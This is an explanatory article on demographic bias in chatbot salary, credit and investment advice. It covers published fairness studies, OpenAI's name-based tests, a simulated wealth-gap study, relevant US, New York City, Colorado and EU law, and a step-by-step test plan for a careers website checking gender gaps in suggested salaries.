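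Having a program do the arithmetic would probably fix most of the homework app's mistakes, but it wouldn't close the pay tool's gap.

A robustness problem can turn into a fairness problem if some people mention their group more often than others. Suppose an app's error rate rises from 2% to 5% whenever users mention their group, and that 20% of disabled users do so, compared with 1% of other users. The overall error rate is then 2.6% for disabled users and about 2% for everyone else, even though the model reacts to every descriptor in the same way.

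### Profiles, memory, forms and pipelines

A deployed model usually processes more text than the user typed. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's memory can store a user's name for later conversations, whether the user states it directly or mentions it in passing. Inflection's chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name. ChatGPT users can also write custom instructions about themselves. A question about pay may therefore reach the model with a demographic cue that the user gave months earlier and has forgotten.

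Demographic descriptors can also reach a model through forms and records. American mortgage lenders have to ask most applicants for their race and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. Lenders store the answers with the applicant's income and debts, so a developer who passes the whole record to a model would include race and sex. Résumés contain names, colleges and memberships that can suggest the same details, and patient records usually state the patient's sex and sometimes their race.

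In an agent pipeline, one model's output becomes the next one's input. One model might summarise a résumé, a second suggest a salary and a third write the offer letter. If the summary describes the applicant as "a young woman", the salary model gets a descriptor that the résumé may not have contained, and the manager who signs the letter sees only the final figure.

Some products are designed to let software act on a model's output without human review. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied decision models built for this use, which return a choice, a score or a yes-or-no answer with a probability attached. Companies already use Jev, a commercial decision model, to score job candidates and screen new clients. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues' summary of an earlier audit, the prices Jev gave differed little between demographic groups, but irrelevant numbers in the prompt changed its answers.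 Prompts written to induce bias changed its probabilities but not the option it selected. This would not affect a program that used only the selected option, but a program that ranked candidates by probability would carry the shift into its ranking.

### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, had access to real conversations, which outside auditors usually lack. They took the first message of a stored chat and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They couldn't replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. The study covered six models, two genders, four racial groups and millions of replies. The researchers used another language model to compare the replies, so that people had to read fewer private chats.

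"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" found no statistically significant differences in reply quality, including accuracy, between genders or races. It compared pairs of replies to the same prompt under different user names, and harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs on randomly chosen English prompts. This is a net rate. If the model advises John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse, the pair counts as a stereotype, but a pair with the advice reversed cancels it out.

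The rate depended on the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The human raters mostly agreed with the model's judgments about gender but less so about race, so the results for race are less certain.

In one published example, a user asked GPT-4o mini, "What is 44:4". Before the final stage of training, the answer for a user named "Melissa" was about a ratio of adults to infants, and the answer for "Anthony" was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After that training, both got the correct answer, 11. In a broader comparison of four models, biases were roughly three to 12 times smaller after the final training than before it.

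An overall stereotype rate below 0.1% doesn't rule out a consistent gap in salary advice. In Born and colleagues' experiment, if one salary figure for a man and one for a woman were picked at random, the man's would be higher about 54% of the time, even for the model with the smallest standardised gap. If every pair that favoured the man counted as a stereotype and every pair that favoured the woman counted as the reverse, the net rate for salary questions would be 54% minus 46%, or 8%. If 1% of all prompts asked for a salary, this would add only 0.08 percentage points to the overall rate. Eloundou and colleagues reduced this problem by reporting results for 66 separate tasks, but those tasks cover only about a third of prompts.

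OpenAI now publishes results from a related test in its system cards. A user gives a male or female name and asks for something, such as a fairy tale, and GPT-4o rates the differences between the replies for harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because they produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use, and reported 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. It considers GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so the scores show no clear trend.

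If the scores are proportions, GPT-5.5's is about 1.1%, more than ten times the upper limit from 2024. This doesn't mean the models have become worse, because the prompts are different and dividing by ten is only a rough correction. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6. The test compares only male and female names and rates stereotypes, not amounts of money, so a company that wants to offer salary advice can't use it to find out whether men and women would get the same figure.

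### How many people ask, and what a gap could cost

Many people ask chatbots about pay. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* estimates that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings, based on automatic classification of a sample of conversations. This is a count of messages, not people, and many of the messages may not ask what salary to request. Nair and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the pay-data company Payscale in which 18% of employees used AI assistants for information about pay.

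OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* notes that pay information is especially hard to find for people starting their careers, changing fields or moving. These users have the most to gain from a chatbot's figure but are the least likely to notice when it is too low.

A suggested number can influence people even when they have good reason to ignore it. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 after it stopped at 65. A chatbot's salary figure is far more relevant than a number on a wheel, so it probably has some influence too. But a competing offer, what a friend in the same job earns, and the employer's budget may also affect the final salary.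 The experiment doesn't show how much of a gap in advice would remain after a negotiation.

Suppose a $5,000 gap in advice becomes a $5,000 gap in starting pay, and both people get 3% raises every year. In year $t$ the gap is $5{,}000 \times 1.03^{t-1}$, and over ten years it adds up to

$$5{,}000\times\frac{1.03^{10}-1}{0.03}\approx \$57{,}300$$

In the tenth year alone, the gap is about $6,500. If prices also rise by 3% a year, the total is worth $50,000 in first-year dollars. If the employer gives only 50 cents for each extra dollar requested, the total falls to about $28,700. A new job with a fixed pay scale could also end the gap early.

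Small differences in investment advice can also accumulate. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study in which 1,000 people wrote requests for advice. The researchers gave these requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people, who then followed the advice from age 22 to 90. Prompts written by women led to nearly $60,000 less wealth than prompts written by men, a difference of about 4%.

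About two thirds of that gap came from the wording of the prompts. Women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used words such as "crypto" and "growth". The remaining third, roughly $20,000, came from the stated gender. With "I am a woman" added to a prompt, the models recommended putting less money into shares than with "I am a man". Shares usually earn more over a lifetime but carry more risk, so the cautious advice isn't necessarily worse for every woman. But there is no reason to give a woman different advice if she hasn't said that she dislikes risk.

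None of these studies shows that biased advice has lowered anyone's real pay or savings. Born and colleagues say that showing this would require evidence of how people behave over time, and Eloundou and colleagues say they can't determine the real-world effects of the differences they found. The MIT study simulated its outcomes.

To study real outcomes, researchers would also need to estimate what people would have done without the chatbot. Suppose a woman would have asked for $125,000 on her own and an equally qualified man for $135,000, but after consulting a chatbot they ask for $138,000 and $140,000. The chatbot's advice is biased by $2,000, but the gap between their requests has shrunk by $8,000. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some job seekers access to a chatbot and others a published pay range, then comparing their final offers.

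### Employment and credit law in the United States

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. An employer that knowingly let a model lower job offers for women would risk this. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A hiring model that never receives anyone's race but scores African American English lower could have this effect.

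Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but an order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending but doesn't mention disparate impact by name. Lenders and regulators long relied on federal rules that recognised disparate impact, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove it from those rules. Disparate treatment remains illegal, and the separate Fair Housing Act still bans discrimination in mortgages. Lenders must also give specific reasons when they deny credit, so a model that outputs "Other" as the reason, as Mistral often did for applications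 from Hispanic areas, causes a legal problem even if its decision is right.

A common first check for disparate impact in hiring is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines issued in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate is a warning sign. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the callback rate for African American names was 0.67 times the rate for White names. One of the audits that Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarise found a ratio below 0.8 for Laya, an open decision model.

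The four-fifths rule, which flags ratios below 0.8, works poorly for amounts of money. If a model suggests a salary of $140,000 for men and $135,000 for women, the ratio is 0.96, which passes. The women's figure would have to be below $112,000 to fail. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares raises or the resulting salaries. Raises of 7% and 10% have a ratio of 0.7 and fail, but on a current salary of $100,000 they lead to salaries of $107,000 and $110,000, which have a ratio of 0.97 and pass.

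### New York City, Colorado and the European Union

New York City has enforced its hiring audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity. The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool has to reach, and it doesn't cover tools that only suggest pay.

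For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median, then compares the shares. This can exaggerate a small gap as much as the four-fifths rule can hide one. If 100 men all got $140,000 and 100 women all got $139,000, every man and no woman would be above the median, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's would be zero even though the amounts differ by less than 1%.

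Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 covering automated decisions about jobs, loans, education, health care and other services. The original version required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to start in February 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to the end of June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement that would start in January 2027. Companies that have been preparing for the 2024 text may need to change their plans to fit the replacement.

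The European Union's AI Act classifies many of the uses in this field as high-risk, including hiring and promotion, judging whether people can repay a loan, grading students, pricing life and health insurance, and emergency triage. Providers of such systems must check their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Companies that use the systems must monitor them and keep logs. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and both the Parliament and the member states favoured December 2, 2027. The duties don't apply yet on that timetable, but Europe's older laws against employment discrimination do, whether or not an employer uses AI.

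### When a chatbot only gives advice

Discrimination law mainly applies to whoever makes the decision. An employer that asks a general chatbot what to offer a candidate is responsible for the offer. The company that supplies the software may share that responsibility in some cases. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

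When a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request, no employer or lender has used the model. Title VII and the credit laws therefore don't usually cover the chatbot's provider, and often nobody is clearly liable for a figure that is too low. She could try a consumer protection claim, especially if the provider had advertised its advice as unbiased. Some states also ban businesses from discriminating against customers, but California's law, the Unruh Act, generally requires intent. She would also have to show that her gender caused the low figure and that it cost her money, which is very hard to do from a single conversation. There seems to be no court ruling yet on such a claim.

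If a woman asks for a lower salary because a chatbot suggested it, her employer can still be liable under the federal Equal Pay Act for paying her less than a man for equal work without a permitted reason. Employers sometimes argue that a difference in negotiation is a permitted reason, and courts have not treated that argument consistently.

In the EU, whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on its intended use, so a general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. But a company that adapts one for a high-risk purpose, such as scoring job applicants, can take on the provider's legal duties. Contracts may also shift responsibility to the company using the model. When Eloundou and colleagues published their study, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited automating high-stakes decisions that affect people's safety, rights or well-being.

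*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that model providers study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom they serve, or at least give outside researchers enough information to do that work. Deployers, who are closer to users, would test their own systems and disclose how they personalise answers. Dividing the work this way makes sense for salary advice, because a provider can't know what profile data or instructions each deployer adds to the prompt.

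### A test plan for a deployer

Before launching a chatbot that suggests what salary to request, a careers website could run the following test for gender. The same test would work for other groups and, with a different margin, for loans or grades.

1. List everything that reaches the model besides the question, including the profile, the stored memory, uploaded résumés and summaries from other models. Run the test on the finished product with all of this in place, because a test of the model alone would miss cues that the website adds.

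2. Choose the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results. For this example, it is $1,000 in either direction. Set a separate limit for the difference in refusal rates.

3. Write 110 cases based on real requests. Each should state the job, its location and the user's qualifications. Have a program insert the cues, and have a person read every template.

4. Make six versions of each case. One has no cue, one has a placebo such as "I am left-handed", two state that the user is a woman or a man, and two use a woman's or a man's first name. Use a different pair of names for each case.

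5. Send each version five times with the settings that real users will get, for a total of 3,300 replies. Record the recommended salary, the range, any refusal and the other advice, since Born and colleagues found differences in suggested benefits as well as pay.

6. Calculate the mean signed gap between men and women separately for names and descriptors. The test passes if both 90% intervals lie entirely between −$1,000 and +$1,000. Compare the placebo with the version that has no cue to see whether personal details change the answers in general.

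7. Compare the figures with actual pay ranges for the jobs. A model that tells everyone to ask for $20,000 too little would pass the gender test.

8. If the test fails, try removing the profile and memory from salary questions, or adding the pay range for the job to the prompt, then repeat the test with new cases. If an interval extends beyond the margin but includes zero, the result is inconclusive, and the website needs more cases before it can launch.

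9. Repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the memory feature changes. After launch, the website could also replay a sample of users' first messages with different names, as OpenAI did, if its privacy policy allows this.

The number of cases comes from a calculation that the website should redo with its own data. Suppose repeated answers have a standard deviation of $4,000, the gap varies between cases with a standard deviation of $2,000, and names within a gender differ by $1,000. With five replies per version, the standard error of the mean gap for names is

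$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{110}\left(\frac{2\times 4{,}000^2}{5}+2{,}000^2+2\times 1{,}000^2\right)}\approx \$336$$

The 90% interval then extends about $550 on either side of the estimate. A system with no average gap would have about an 80% chance of passing the test for names. With 30 cases, the interval would extend more than $1,000 on either side, and even a system with no average gap could not pass.

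For a product that scores people or chooses between them, the website should also change the order of the options and candidates. Mozo Quesada and colleagues recommend that buyers insist on models whose scores don't depend on the order. If software acts on the scores without review, the test should follow each score through to the final decision, because even a small gap can move someone below a cutoff.
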